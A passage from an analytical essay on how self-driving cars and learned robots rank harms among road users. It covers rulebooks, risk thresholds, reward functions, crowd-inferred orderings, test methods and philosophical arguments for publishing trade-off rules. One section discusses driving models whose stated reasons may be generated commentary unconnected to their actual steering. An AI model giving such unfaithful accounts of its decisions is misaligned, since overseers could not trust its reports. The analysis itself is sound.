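| Being hit from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| Being hit by the large truck | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| Interfering with a right turn | 50 | 100% if the car plans to turn, otherwise 0% | 50 or 0 |
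| Losing information from the camera | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Losing information from another sensor | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |

The arithmetic is correct. If the car is going straight, the expected penalties for changing lanes add up to 8. Knowing the state of the light is worth 100, and changing lanes raises the chance of reading it correctly from 60% to 90%, a gain of 30. The score is therefore 30 − 8 = 22, above the example's threshold of 10, so the car changes lanes. If the car plans to turn right, the penalties rise to 58 and it stays in its lane.

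The weights also imply trade-offs that aren't stated in the patent. Hitting a pedestrian has 2,000 times the weight of interfering with a right turn. All else equal, a planner using these figures would accept up to a 1 in 2,000 extra chance of hitting a pedestrian to avoid interfering with a turn. A car that took such a chance once a day would hit somebody about every five and a half years, which most people would surely find unacceptable. Yet the table satisfies the principle that pedestrians matter most, since hitting one has by far the highest weight, so readers would need the numbers to see the problem.

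Like Google's lane-positioning patent, this one is not proof of what runs in Waymo's cars. Teller and Lombrozo call the details of the example illustrative, and the decision it describes is whether to move for a better view, not how to crash. Waymo later obtained another patent with the same title (Teller and Lombrozo 2022), so it evidently thought the idea worth protecting.

### Rulebooks

Engineers at the self-driving company nuTonomy used a format that can mix strict and weighted orderings. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) defines a rulebook as a set of rules with priorities between them. Each rule assigns a violation score, which is zero if the car complied and increases with the severity of the violation. A speed-limit rule might count the seconds spent above the limit, and a rule about harm might measure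 the kinetic energy a crash transfers to human bodies. Engineers need scores rather than a yes or no because the car will sometimes have to break a rule and should then break it as little as possible.

Engineers can rank one rule above another, rank two equally, or leave two unranked, so the priorities don't have to form a single list. One path is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule. A single list without ties gives a strict ordering. Engineers can combine the scores for equally ranked rules in a weighted sum.

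Censi and colleagues use the example of a stationary vehicle partly blocking the lane to show what happens when rules are left unranked. A self-driving car can squeeze past within its lane or cross the line to leave more room. If nobody has ranked lane keeping against clearance, the rulebook permits either. The planner crossed the line when the engineers ranked clearance first, but stayed in its lane and passed close to the vehicle when they ranked lane keeping first. The experts who considered the cyclist and the double yellow line faced much the same conflict.

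In another of their experiments, the engineers ranked collisions by blame. According to the planner's data, two vehicles had appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, moving slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could not stop in time. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to brake and so a slower crash. When avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault took priority over avoiding those caused by others, the car stayed in its own lane and hit the vehicle that was driving on the wrong side. That crash was faster, but the car was not to blame. Censi and colleagues also find the idea of accepting a faster crash to avoid blame in Mobileye's published safety model. A company could truthfully say of either rulebook that avoiding collisions comes first.

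At the time, nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the driving rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, sorted into about a dozen priority groups. Some would cover rare cases, such as "do not scare farm animals". They stress that their published examples are simplified and are not the exact specification in the cars.

They also argue that engineers should not choose the most important priorities. They propose that public regulation set the rules on safety and liability, and that manufacturers fill in the rest. Censi and colleagues prove that a manufacturer can rank two unranked rules, merge equally ranked ones, or add a new rule at the bottom without reversing any preference in the original rulebook. A regulator could therefore publish a partial rulebook and check that each company's version extends it. But the regulator's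 rulebook might not settle what a cyclist wants to know, such as whether clearance comes before lane keeping.

### Thresholds and measures of risk

The 2019 rulebooks score what has already happened, whereas a planner has to choose before it knows how others will behave. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, who also worked on the 2019 paper, therefore adds two settings to each rule: a way of measuring risk and an acceptable level of it. If ρ is the measured risk of breaking a rule and γ is the acceptable level, the rule's score becomes

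max(ρ − γ, 0)

All paths below the threshold count as equally good on that rule, and the planner moves on to the next one.

This solves the one-in-a-million case. If the threshold for serious injury is one in 100,000 and both paths are below it, the planner compares repair costs and the car brakes. But the same problem returns just above the threshold. Suppose braking carries a risk of 1.1 in 100,000 and swerving carries a risk of 1 in 100,000. The difference is still one in a million, but the car swerves and does 20,000 euros of damage to avoid it. Below the threshold, it would not accept any property damage for the same reduction in risk.

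The measure of risk matters too. Take the original example, with a 2% risk to the cyclist and a 0.1% risk to the occupant, and score a serious injury as 1. With the threshold at zero and injury strictly above property, four standard measures give different results:

| Measure of risk | Braking | Swerving | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average outcome | 0.02 | 0.001 | Swerves |
| Worst possible outcome | 1 | 1 | Brakes, because the injuries tie and braking damages no property |
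| Harm that the car will not exceed 90% of the time | 0 | 0 | Brakes, for the same reason |
| Average of the worst 10% of outcomes | 0.2 | 0.01 | Swerves |

All four cars put people before property. Wongpiromsarn suggests that a designer could start from a regulator's rulebook, which is written for judging behaviour after the event, and add the risk measures needed for planning. In that case, even if the regulator published its entire rulebook, people could not tell from it which of the four cars to expect.

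Priorities may also have to change with the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of test scenarios for driving software, gives the example of an ambulance on duty, for which progress may rank above keeping to the correct side of the road. Full disclosure would then have to include the conditions for switching between rulebooks.

Even when the rules are fully written down, a car has limited time to search for the best path, and different search methods can find different paths. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) compares two methods using the same five driving rules. They tied in 117 of 150 scenarios. In a traffic jam where another vehicle cut in and braked, one method moved the car into a free lane and the other kept it waiting behind. Wongpiromsarn's *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) partly addresses this problem with a search method that can stop at any time and return a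 plan with a proven limit on how far it falls short of the best available. The proof assumes that engineers know how sharply risk can change when the plan changes slightly, which is hard to know on a busy street.

### Dividing risk between people

Ranking injury above property doesn't help when the choice is between injuring a cyclist and injuring an oncoming driver. Geisslinger and colleagues built their planner mainly for this problem, and it follows five principles. One is a threshold, the maximum acceptable risk. The planner considers a path above the threshold only if it has no acceptable one, and then it ignores delay and comfort and looks only at risk. The other four principles go into a weighted cost:

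- **Overall risk (B):** the average expected harm across all road users.
- **Equality (E):** the average difference in expected harm between pairs of road users.
- **Worst injury (M):** the most severe injury anyone could suffer, however unlikely it is.
- **Responsibility (R):** a discount on the risk of people who helped to create the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule. The discount never reaches 100%, and motor vehicles always carry a little responsibility because of their mass.

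The risk part of a path's cost is then

w_B·B + w_E·E + w_M·M − w_B·R

*An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024), a doctoral thesis that develops the planner further, gives an example in which the principles conflict. Nobody in the example is responsible for the danger. In option A, one person has an 80% chance of an injury scored 0.6, and a second person is safe. In option B, the first person has a 70% chance of an injury scored 0.4, and the second has a 20% chance of the worst possible injury, scored 1.

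| | Option A | Option B | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall risk | 0.24 | 0.24 | Neither |
| Inequality | 0.48 | 0.08 | B |
| Worst injury | 0.6 | 1.0 | A |

With equal weights the two options tie, because B's advantage on equality is as large as A's on the worst injury. Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights in their first tests and left the proper values to a future social consensus. For the thesis, Geisslinger set the weights using averages from an online survey with 247 usable responses, mostly from men and with Germans heavily overrepresented. The weights were 0.53 for overall risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for the worst injury, and with them the planner chooses A.

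Geisslinger then ran this "ethical" planner through 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, alongside a selfish planner that minimised only the car's own risk, one that used only the equality principle, and a baseline that did not consider risk. The table adds up the harm from the resulting crashes. (Geisslinger reports a total for everyone outside the car and a separate figure for vulnerable road users, so the column for other vehicles comes from subtracting one from the other.)

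| Planner | The car itself | Vulnerable road users | Other vehicles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Baseline | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |

Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical one cut harm to vulnerable road users by more than half, but it raised harm to the car's own occupants by about 6% and harm to people in other vehicles by about a third. The increase for people in other vehicles is easy to miss in the thesis because total harm to everyone outside the car still fell. A company could truthfully advertise this planner as safer for cyclists without mentioning that it increases harm to people in other vehicles.

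The equality principle alone was best for vulnerable road users but produced a third more total harm than the ethical planner. A planner can make risks more equal either by lowering one person's risk or by raising another's.

I would not put much weight on the exact figures.

There were few simulated crashes, many scenarios were deliberately difficult, and the other road users did not react to the car. Because they did not react, Geisslinger could not test the responsibility principle. In the earlier tests with equal weights, the ethical planner exposed vulnerable road users to less risk than the selfish one, but the harm to people outside the car in the simulated crashes was similar for both.

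The threshold had clearer effects. In one scenario, a car came up behind a slow scooter on a country road with heavy oncoming traffic. Without a threshold, the car overtook because the penalty for driving slowly outweighed the risk. With a maximum acceptable risk of 10⁻⁷, it stayed behind. Geisslinger found that the threshold's effect depends on how far ahead the planner looks. If it looks one second ahead instead of two, it cannot assess the risk of overtaking properly and may start a manoeuvre it would otherwise have rejected. Readers can therefore learn little from a published threshold unless they also know the planning horizon.

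A stricter threshold was not always safer either. Total harm across the 2,000 scenarios fell from 15.21 with no threshold to 12.00 with a threshold of 10⁻⁵, then rose to 12.73 at 10⁻⁶. Harm probably rose because slowing down or stopping can cause crashes when the simulated traffic behind does not react.

Tolksdorf and colleagues, who compared selfish and balanced planners in 2026, object that Geisslinger's planner estimates risk only from the car's perspective. This is only partly fair, because the planner distinguishes a cyclist's injury from a driver's when it estimates harm, but it ignores how well other people can predict the car's movements. For example, a driver who has the car in their blind spot cannot get out of its way. When Tolksdorf and colleagues included other drivers' uncertainty about the car, it merged into a narrow gap if those drivers could predict its movements well, and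 otherwise waited for a larger gap further back.

*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) uses a risk formula similar to the planner's as a penalty while training a system to drive by trial and error. Engineers still write the penalty, but the training determines how the car responds to it, so a reader can no longer tell from the formula alone which path the car will choose.

### What a reader could predict

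Suppose the company behind the car in the brake-or-swerve example publishes only the principles that people come before property and that vulnerable road users get special protection. A reader would probably guess that the car swerves when the cyclist faces a 2% risk, but couldn't tell what it does about a one-in-a-million risk or how much room it leaves when it overtakes.

The ordering helps most when it contains a distinction people would not expect. If the company discloses that it treats at-fault collisions as worse than other collisions, a reader can predict that the car will stay in its lane and hit a vehicle on the wrong side of the road. If it discloses a weighted ordering of injury and property damage, the reader learns that enough property damage can outweigh an injury, but not how much.

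With the numbers, the reader can calculate that, at 2 million euros per serious injury, braking costs 40,000 euros and swerving costs 22,000, so the car swerves. However, the planner uses its own estimate of the risk. If it estimates the risk to the cyclist at 1% instead of 2%, braking costs 20,000 euros and the car brakes. To predict what the car will do on a real street, the reader also needs to know how it estimates probability and severity, and how far ahead it looks.

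Someone with the skill to run the code can do this, provided that the company also releases the trained prediction network and the sensor inputs. Test results are more useful to most people, because a cyclist can understand a measured passing distance without knowing any of the weights. A few demonstrations would not be enough, though. Geisslinger found that the selfish and ethical planners chose such similar paths that the difference was hardly noticeable in any single scenario, even though harm to vulnerable road users differed by more than half over 2,000 scenarios. Cyclists would need results from a similarly large set of tests, with separate figures for each group of road users, to find out which kind of planner the car behind them uses.

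## Trade-offs learned from data

When engineers set a planner's weights by hand, the company can publish them. A neural network that has learned to drive contains millions of numbers, none of which is labelled as the weight given to cyclists. The network still determines how much room to leave them, so it divides risk among road users just as a written rule does.

### How training produces a ranking

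Engineers can train a car by imitation, which means showing a network recordings of human driving and adjusting it until its paths resemble the human ones. Suppose the drivers in the recordings leave cyclists 1.5 metres when the opposite lane is empty and 90 centimetres when a lorry is coming. The network will learn to do the same, leaving the cyclist 60 centimetres less room to stay away from the lorry, though nobody decided that this trade-off was fair.

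A network that imitates people also copies their mistakes. *Interpretable Modelling of Driving Behaviors in Interactive Driving Scenarios* (2019) describes how human drivers depart systematically from the choices with the best expected result, particularly when reacting to each other. Ordinary recordings also contain very few crashes, so the network has little training data for the moments when the trade-off matters most.

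The other main method is reinforcement learning. The network tries actions, usually in a simulator, and a reward function written by engineers scores the results. Training then favours the behaviour that earns the highest total score. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sort the usual objectives into safety, comfort, progress and traffic rules. They criticise how published functions combine these objectives, and say the functions don't adjust to context. For example, a penalty for leaving the lane may be the same whether the car is drifting or making room for a cyclist.

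The trade-offs a car learns depend on which examples it sees most often in training, as well as on the penalties. Li and Okhrin penalise their network for expected harm, and they also replay dangerous moments more often because such moments are rare in real traffic data. Two companies could use identical penalties and get cars that behave differently if only one replayed near misses with cyclists.

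Learned systems often have hand-written parts around them. Li and Okhrin's network chooses only a target speed and sideways position, and conventional software plans a smooth path and follows it. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes layers of semantic, physical and operational safeguards for the company's robots, and compares them to slices of Swiss cheese because no single layer stops everything.

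A written check typically rules out some paths and leaves the choice among the rest to the network. If a check stops the car from passing within a metre of a cyclist, the network still determines whether it passes at 1.1 metres or 1.8. A company could therefore publish all its checks and disclose very little about how its cars divide risk in ordinary driving.

### The crash risk a reward accepts

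A company can publish its reward function even if it can't explain the network. Readers can then work out the crash risk that the function implies is acceptable, using a method from *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021).

They compare three outcomes: the car completes its trip, it crashes halfway, or it stays parked. Call the total points for these R_success, R_crash and R_idle. If the chance of a crash is *p*, setting off earns on average

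(1 − p) × R_success + p × R_crash

The reward is indifferent between driving and staying parked when this average equals R_idle. Solving for *p* gives

p = (R_success − R_idle) / (R_success − R_crash)

At any lower risk of a crash, the car scores better by driving. (Knox and colleagues solve for the chance of success instead, which is 1 − *p*.)

One of their cases is a reward function that Isele and colleagues published in 2018 for a car turning at an intersection. The car loses 0.01 points every fifth of a second, gains 1 point for completing the turn and loses 10 for a collision. Knox and colleagues assume that a successful turn takes four seconds, which earns 0.8 points. A crash halfway through earns −10.1, and waiting until the 20-second time limit runs out earns −1. So

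p = (0.8 + 1) / (0.8 + 10.1) ≈ 0.165

Turning has a higher expected reward than waiting even when the turn has a 16% chance of ending in a crash. To lower that accepted risk to one in a million, the collision penalty would have to rise from 10 points to about 1.8 million.

Because this reward deducts points for crashes, training lowers the risk of a crash as far as it can, so the car would not necessarily crash on one turn in six. But if training went badly and the car could do no better than one crash in ten turns, turning would still earn more points on average than not turning.

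Other published functions were worse. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications and could make the calculation for nine. In seven of the nine, crashing halfway scored higher than staying parked, although one of those seven was for a racing game. In a 2018 system called CIRL, they calculated, driving at 60 km/h earned the car 600 points a second and hitting another vehicle lost it 100, which it could earn back in about a sixth of a second. Even the strictest of the nine functions would have allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes as Knox and colleagues estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers.

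The collision penalties are low because a high penalty early in training, when the network drives badly, may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that engineers can start with a small penalty and raise it as the driving improves. A company that did this would have to disclose the final penalty, and preferably the schedule of increases too.

These were research systems, mostly running in simulators, and a company selling rides has much stronger reasons to get its penalties right. The review is more useful for showing what readers of a published reward function would need to look for. In 13 of the 19 publications, the function rewarded a style of driving as well as good results, for instance by penalising the car for changing lanes or leaving the centre of its lane. Someone who checked only the collision penalties would miss that such a car loses points every time it moves over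 to give a cyclist room.

The weights may not reflect anyone's moral judgement either. Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had chosen their functions, and all eight had adjusted them by trial and error until the car drove satisfactorily. Published descriptions can also omit details that affect what the car learns. Only one of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied most closely fully described the reward, the discount on future points, the length of a time step and the conditions that end a drive.

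Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every cost and benefit in money, which would at least make a published function easier to judge. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at 11.6 million dollars in 2020, so readers could see whether a company's figure was far below that.

### Orderings inferred from people's choices

Developers can also ask people which of two ways of driving is better and find the ordering that best fits the answers. Helou, Dusi and colleagues tried this at the self-driving company Motional in *The Reasonable Crowd* (2021). They made videos of a car driving through 92 simulated traffic scenes in several ways. Sixty-five people with long driving experience in North America watched pairs of videos and picked the more reasonable driving in each, giving 40,560 answers about 1,682 pairs.

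For each video, the researchers then measured how badly the car had broken each of 14 rules, such as keeping clear of pedestrians or staying in lane. Statistical models learned from the answers how much each violation mattered. The simplest type, a logistic regression, reduces the ordering to 14 weights, one per rule, and picks the video with the lower weighted total.

| Ordering | Agreement with the crowd's combined verdict |
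|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees, hard to read) | 82.3% |
| Logistic regression (one weight per rule) | 79.1% |
| Experts' rulebook, with a small decision tree for pairs it left unranked | 78.4% |
| The median participant | 84.1% |

The experts wrote their rulebook without seeing the data, so coming this close is a good result. The averages also hide a serious error. In one scene the car hits either a pedestrian or another vehicle, and 29 of 34 people thought hitting the vehicle was more reasonable. The rulebook gives the same answer because it ranks collisions with pedestrians as the worst violation. But both the logistic regression and the random forest ranked the video in which the car hits the pedestrian as more reasonable. Only about 14% of the pairs involved a collision, so the models had learned mostly from lane positions and clearances. A company could truthfully advertise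 82% agreement with the public while using an ordering that makes this error.

The rulebook's errors were different. In one pair, the car either passed much too close to a vehicle on its right or strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. All 14 people who saw the pair accepted the straying, but the rulebook ranked the close pass higher because it put staying on the correct side strictly above clearance.

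The scenes contained no bicycles, so none of this shows how much room people want cars to leave for cyclists. It was sometimes unclear from the videos whether the car had hit anything.

*ScenicRules* repeated the exercise on the same data with a new rulebook, which matched the crowd's choice on 80.9% of pairs. Reordering the rules separately for each scene raised this to about 86%, but that figure is inflated because the reordering used the same answers it was scored against. In one scene, where several pedestrians walk up close to the car, the standard rulebook ranked changing lanes to get away from them above holding course. Most people preferred that the car hold its course, apparently because the pedestrians had caused the problem. An ordering that ignores who created the danger will get cases like this wrong, whatever its weights.

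People also disagree with each other, and some datasets leave out the cases that show it. *DriveJudge* (2026) tests driving scores against 862 human-verified choices between two paths, excluding ambiguous cases. That makes sense for testing whether a score catches bad driving, but the ambiguous cases are likely to include the trade-offs that people argue about. Helou and colleagues kept their ambiguous cases. On the pairs that divided participants most evenly, the orderings they examined in detail agreed with the crowd only 54 to 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

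An ordering of harms inferred from crowd data describes the crowd's preferences. It describes how the car behaves only if the developer builds it into the planner or trains the network on it, and that training may not have worked.

### Varying a scene until the choice flips

Measuring behaviour avoids that problem, because the tester doesn't need to know where the car's ordering came from. On a test track, the car could follow a dummy cyclist while a dummy lorry approaches. The tester starts the lorry a little further away each time until the car overtakes instead of waiting, and records the distance. Then the tester moves the cyclist 20 centimetres further out, or wets the road, and repeats the test.

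The flip points can reveal an exchange rate between risks. Suppose the car has two lines past the cyclist and is just on the point of switching from one to the other. If delay and comfort are the same on both, the two risks must count equally:

w_cyclist × (reduction in risk to the cyclist) = w_others × (increase in risk to everyone else)

In an invented case, a car moves over, which cuts a cyclist's chance of serious injury by 2 in 10 million but raises the chance for people in the car and a lorry by 3 in 10 million. The car acts as if an injury to the cyclist were at least 1.5 times as bad as an injury to anyone else.

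The calculation uses the tester's estimates of risk, whereas the car acts on its own estimates. A car that passes too close may give too little weight to cyclists' safety, or it may have miscalculated where the handlebars end. A learned system also may not have a single exchange rate. The same test might give 0.7 instead of 1.5 at a higher speed, which a regulator would want to know.

A single observation provides much less information. *ScenicRules* describes two real incidents in which a car had to make a trade-off. When a scooter rider fell in front of a Waymo car, the car swerved into the next lane and nearly into oncoming traffic. A Tesla entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, which *ScenicRules* interprets as putting passenger comfort above staying on the correct side of the road. That may be right, but a car that mistook the puddle for a solid obstacle would have done the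 same. Only further tests, for example with a dark patch of dry tarmac, could distinguish the two explanations.

Testers can automate the search for bad behaviour. The *ScenicRules* software varies speeds, braking strength and distances within a scene and uses the result of each run to choose the next. This finds failures efficiently, but the share of runs that fail does not measure how often a car would fail in normal traffic, because the software picks conditions that are likely to cause failures.

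To estimate a rate, testers need random trials, and a lot of them. Suppose a car completes 3,000 independent overtakes without once coming closer to the cyclist than it should. If its true rate of violations were 1 in 1,000, the chance of such a clean record would be

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

So the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the violation rate is below about 1 in 1,000. For the hypothetical fleet that overtakes cyclists 100 million times a year, that still allows up to 100,000 violations a year. Ruling out a rate above one in ten million would take around 30 million clean trials. Simulators can run that many, but the result is only as reliable as the simulator. The trials must also be independent and resemble real traffic, which rules out using 3,000 slight variations on one sunny street.

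Flip tests need far fewer runs because the tester is looking for a threshold that the car crosses every time. They work well for everyday passing distances but poorly for rare violations.

### Written rules for learned robots

Google DeepMind has tried to use plain-language rules to steer robots whose behavior is learned from data. A language model uses these rules, called a robot constitution, to judge whether an action is acceptable. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) describes a way to generate constitutions automatically from real-world data, so the rules are learned, but people can still read and edit them.

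The same paper introduced the ASIMOV benchmark, a large set of safety-relevant situations made with text and image generators. The model answers yes or no to judge instructions to a robot. Its alignment rate was 84.3% with the best generated constitution, higher than with constitutions written by people. That rate is the average of 87.7% in normal mode and 80.9% in an adversarial mode.

Without any constitution, the model scored 83.6% in normal mode. Adding the constitution removed about a quarter of the wrong answers, leaving about one answer in eight wrong. Most of the model's judgement about danger evidently came from its earlier training, which nobody can read. Someone who studied the constitution would learn what the developer intended and get a rough guide to the model's verdicts.

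People would learn less from a robot's published constitution about how it moves than about which tasks it accepts. A model may correctly refuse an instruction to carry hot oil past a child, yet the software controlling the arm may swing the pan too close during a task the model has approved. The published version of *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* argues that constitutions are an ideal way to govern robots because people can understand and change them. But changing a constitution helps govern a robot only if the robot's behaviour changes too. A developer could test this by deleting a rule and checking which of the robot's actions change.

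Later work moves closer to physical behaviour. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, by Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, presents a second version of ASIMOV, which tests whether models understand, for instance, that a box may be too heavy to lift or that a robot shouldn't hand hot coffee to a child. In July 2026, Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reported significant gains in following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. The new model stopped a humanoid robot when somebody came close and let it resume only once the area was clear. Google also announced a benchmark that tests whether a model enforces safety constraints, monitors its surroundings, recognises physically impossible tasks and asks a human when unsure.

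"Safety" covers several different things in such announcements. The model card from Google DeepMind (2026) also reports that the model performs about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash on policies against harmful content, which concern the model's output, not how a robot moves.

These abilities are useful, but none of them is a ranking of harms. Stopping whenever a person approaches avoids most trade-offs and is a sensible policy for a robot in a warehouse. It works less well in a kitchen, where a robot that freezes while holding a pan of hot oil may leave the oil within a child's reach. The developer must decide whether the robot should stand still, back away or put the pan down, and each choice carries some risk of a burn, a spill or a fire.

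### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

Some driving models now give a reason in words for the path they plan, such as "slowing down because the cyclist may pull out". If these reasons were accurate, a company could publish them as a running record of how its cars rank risks.

*nuReasoning* (2026) is a dataset meant to teach models to reason about unusual traffic situations. Its annotations start from the path the car actually took. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, labels the action that matches this path. It then uses a four-level hierarchy of priorities to explain why the car took the path, and people check the result. The hierarchy played no part in choosing the path, so a model trained on these examples could become very good at justifying its movements without the justifications influencing its steering.

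*Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs* (2026) compares explanations written with knowledge of the car's real future path against explanations from a "causal planning" setting. In 200 blind comparisons, two judges preferred the causal planning version 121 times and the other 48 times, with 31 ties. Knowing the path in advance therefore seems to make explanations worse. But the judges rated whether the reasons fitted the scene and made sense, which doesn't establish that the reasons were true.

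A better check is to change what the explanation mentions. If the explanation is that the car moved left to give a cyclist room, the tester can remove the cyclist from the simulated scene and rerun it. If the car still moves left, the cyclist was not the reason, or at least not the whole reason. Until a company has done this on a large scale, it should describe such explanations as generated commentary, especially because it might be liable for a false description of how its cars decide.

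### Specified and learned orderings compared

A specified ordering is easier to read, though its definitions matter more than they appear to. *ScenicRules* tests a change to how its rulebook measures driving on the correct side of the road, based on the car's centre point instead of its whole body. The change altered which path ranked higher in 69 pairs and which rule decided the ranking in 171. Anyone publishing a rulebook should also publish how each rule is measured.

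Learned orderings are slightly more accurate on the crowd data, but that accuracy doesn't show how well a system drives. *ScenicRules* also searched for failures in two simulated drivers, one that followed a set path by fixed rules and one trained on rewards. In everyday scenes with pedestrians or cyclists, the reward-trained driver broke at least one rule in 97.7% of runs and the rule-based driver in 86.4%. Many of these violations were minor, since the rules include staying near the centre of the lane. In near-accidents with pedestrians or cyclists, the reward-trained driver did better. Its violations averaged 0.105, against 0.265 for the rule-based driver, on a scale from 0 to 1 that counts higher-ranked rules more heavily. A more sophisticated rule-based planner might well have closed that gap.

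The near-accident result fits the usual argument for learning, that engineers can't foresee everything. Helou and colleagues point out that a rulebook with *n* rules requires n(n − 1)/2 decisions about which rule outranks which. A rulebook with 14 rules requires 91 decisions and one with 200 requires 19,900, although grouping similar rules saves much of the work. A trained network needs none of these decisions and will produce a path in any situation, including ones unlike anything in its training.

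The learned model, however, does not indicate which of its rankings are guesses. The experts' rulebook could not rank 118 of the 1,682 pairs, mostly because it does not rank clearance on the left against clearance on the right. These gaps are awkward for a planner, but they show the public exactly which trade-offs the developer hasn't decided.

The effects of a software update are easier to trace when engineers have specified the ordering than when a network has learned it. An engineer who changes one weight can say which one, and a reader can work out which decisions it affects. Retraining a network may change all of its numbers, so new recordings from motorways could alter how the car passes bicycles in town. The company therefore has to retest the car after every update. If it reruns the same flip tests each time and publishes the results that changed, a cyclist could find out that the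 car used to wait for a lorry 120 metres away and now pulls out in front of it.

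## The case for publication

A cyclist cannot tell from a few passing cars how much risk their maker has chosen to put on cyclists, and the law does not oblige the company to publish it. The argument that companies should publish it anyway has four premises:

1. If someone imposes a risk on other people, those people have a right to know the terms.
2. A harm-tradeoff rule is one of the terms.
3. People who know the rule can object to it, choose whether to accept the risk, or seek a correction.
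4. Nothing else gives them these opportunities as well as publication does.

The German commission's Rule 12 and China's "right to know" more or less presuppose that people have such a right. Philosophers have argued about this right since the eighteenth century.

### The right to know the terms

In 1795 Immanuel Kant proposed a test for political action, under which an action that affects other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it could not survive being public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) points out that passing the test doesn't make a principle right, and that the test is hypothetical. A principle passes if it could withstand publicity, so a company could pass without publishing anything. The philosopher David Luban argues that the best way to get officials to choose policies that could withstand publicity is to make it more likely that the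 policies will have to withstand it.

The result of the test also depends on how precisely someone states the principle. If the police announced the date of a raid on the mafia, the raid would fail, but nobody thinks keeping the date secret makes it unjust. The general principle that police may surprise suspects easily passes the test. Likewise, "we give cyclists extra room" could pass even if the exact gap at which a car gives way did not. So Kant's test can't determine how much detail a company owes the public.

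Luban suggests that if publicity would defeat a policy, that counts against the policy only when the people defeating it would have good moral grounds. Suppose a company counts a cyclist's injury as half as bad as a passenger's, and could not keep doing so in public because cyclists would protest. That is a sign that the weights are unjust. It is not a sign of injustice if the only obstacle is that impatient drivers would use the numbers to push in.

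John Rawls wanted everyone in a just society to know its rules and to know that others know them. He also wanted the rules to be clear enough to follow, and people to be able to check whether others comply, at least overall. We can see whether people generally drop litter without watching each person, and a cyclist could similarly check a fleet's passing distances without judging every pass. The EU regulation's phrase "appropriate distances" would be too vague to meet Rawls's standard.

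Rawls was writing about a society's main institutions, which do not include a car's planner. But roads are public, the state enforces the rules on them, and in many places it must approve a driverless fleet. One argument for public rules in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that people can accept a constraint as their own only if they know what it is and why it exists. That seems to apply to someone sharing a lane with a robotaxi, though this extends Rawls and a company could reasonably contest it.

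### Sidgwick's defence of secrecy

Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, thought that an act could be right if done secretly and wrong if done openly. A few well-chosen lies might do good, for example, but if everyone came to regard lying as acceptable, people would lie far too often. Sidgwick added that this doctrine should itself stay fairly secret.

A car company could use the same reasoning. Suppose the planner that kills the fewest people gives cyclists a little less room than they would like. If publishing this would turn so many people against the cars that the roads stayed as dangerous as they are now, secrecy would save lives, and a utilitarian would have a reason to keep the weights secret.

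In *Konsekwencjalizm i tajemnica* (2013), the Polish version of a 2010 paper, de Lazari-Radek and Singer defend Sidgwick with a series of cases. In one, a general secretly spares a deserter who has two small children. The army would fight less well if soldiers learned that fathers could desert without punishment, but only one or two trusted people know, so sparing him does no harm. In another, a surgeon could secretly kill one patient and use the organs to save four. They accept that the killing would be right if secrecy were perfect, but add that nobody should recommend it.

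A fleet's harm-tradeoff rule is poorly suited to this kind of secrecy. The general makes one decision that hardly anyone knows about, whereas the rule runs for years, many employees can read it, every pass leaves evidence of it, and a court may order the company to hand it over. A utilitarian who wants to hide the rule has to count the damage a leak would do, and people would presumably react worse to a concealed rule than to the same rule published at the start.

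De Lazari-Radek and Singer also give five reasons why people who judge acts by their consequences should usually favour openness. The most relevant is that openness allows criticism. They imagine colonial administrators who discuss how to govern among themselves but never with the people they govern, and come to believe that whatever suits the empire is best. A company that earns money from passengers and nothing from cyclists faces a similar temptation.

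Singer's example of secret morality is fairly mild. In an interview with Joe Walker, reprinted in *Singer's Noble Lie Revisited*, he agreed that it may be best to tell the public to give 10% of their income to the poor, even if the well-off ought to give more. But he would admit this to anyone who had thought about it and asked. A company that followed this example could put a simple principle on its website, but it would have to give the real weights to a cyclist who asked for them.

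Philosophers still disagree about whether moral rules have to be public. De Lazari-Radek and Singer criticised Brad Hooker, who replied in *Publicity in morality* (2010) that moral rules must be suitable for teaching and for justifying one's behaviour to others. Eggleston argues in *Rejecting the Publicity Condition* (2013) that the usual defences of a publicity requirement fail.

Even a utilitarian could accept another argument for publication. Cholbi (2021) argues in *What's wrong with esoteric morality* that people who bear a burden know things about it that others can't find out, so nobody can show that a division of burdens is justified without consulting them. For example, a planner that minimises expected injury scores a very close pass as harmless if the car doesn't touch the bicycle. But the cyclist may have been frightened enough to give up cycling, and an engineer would never learn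 that from collision data.

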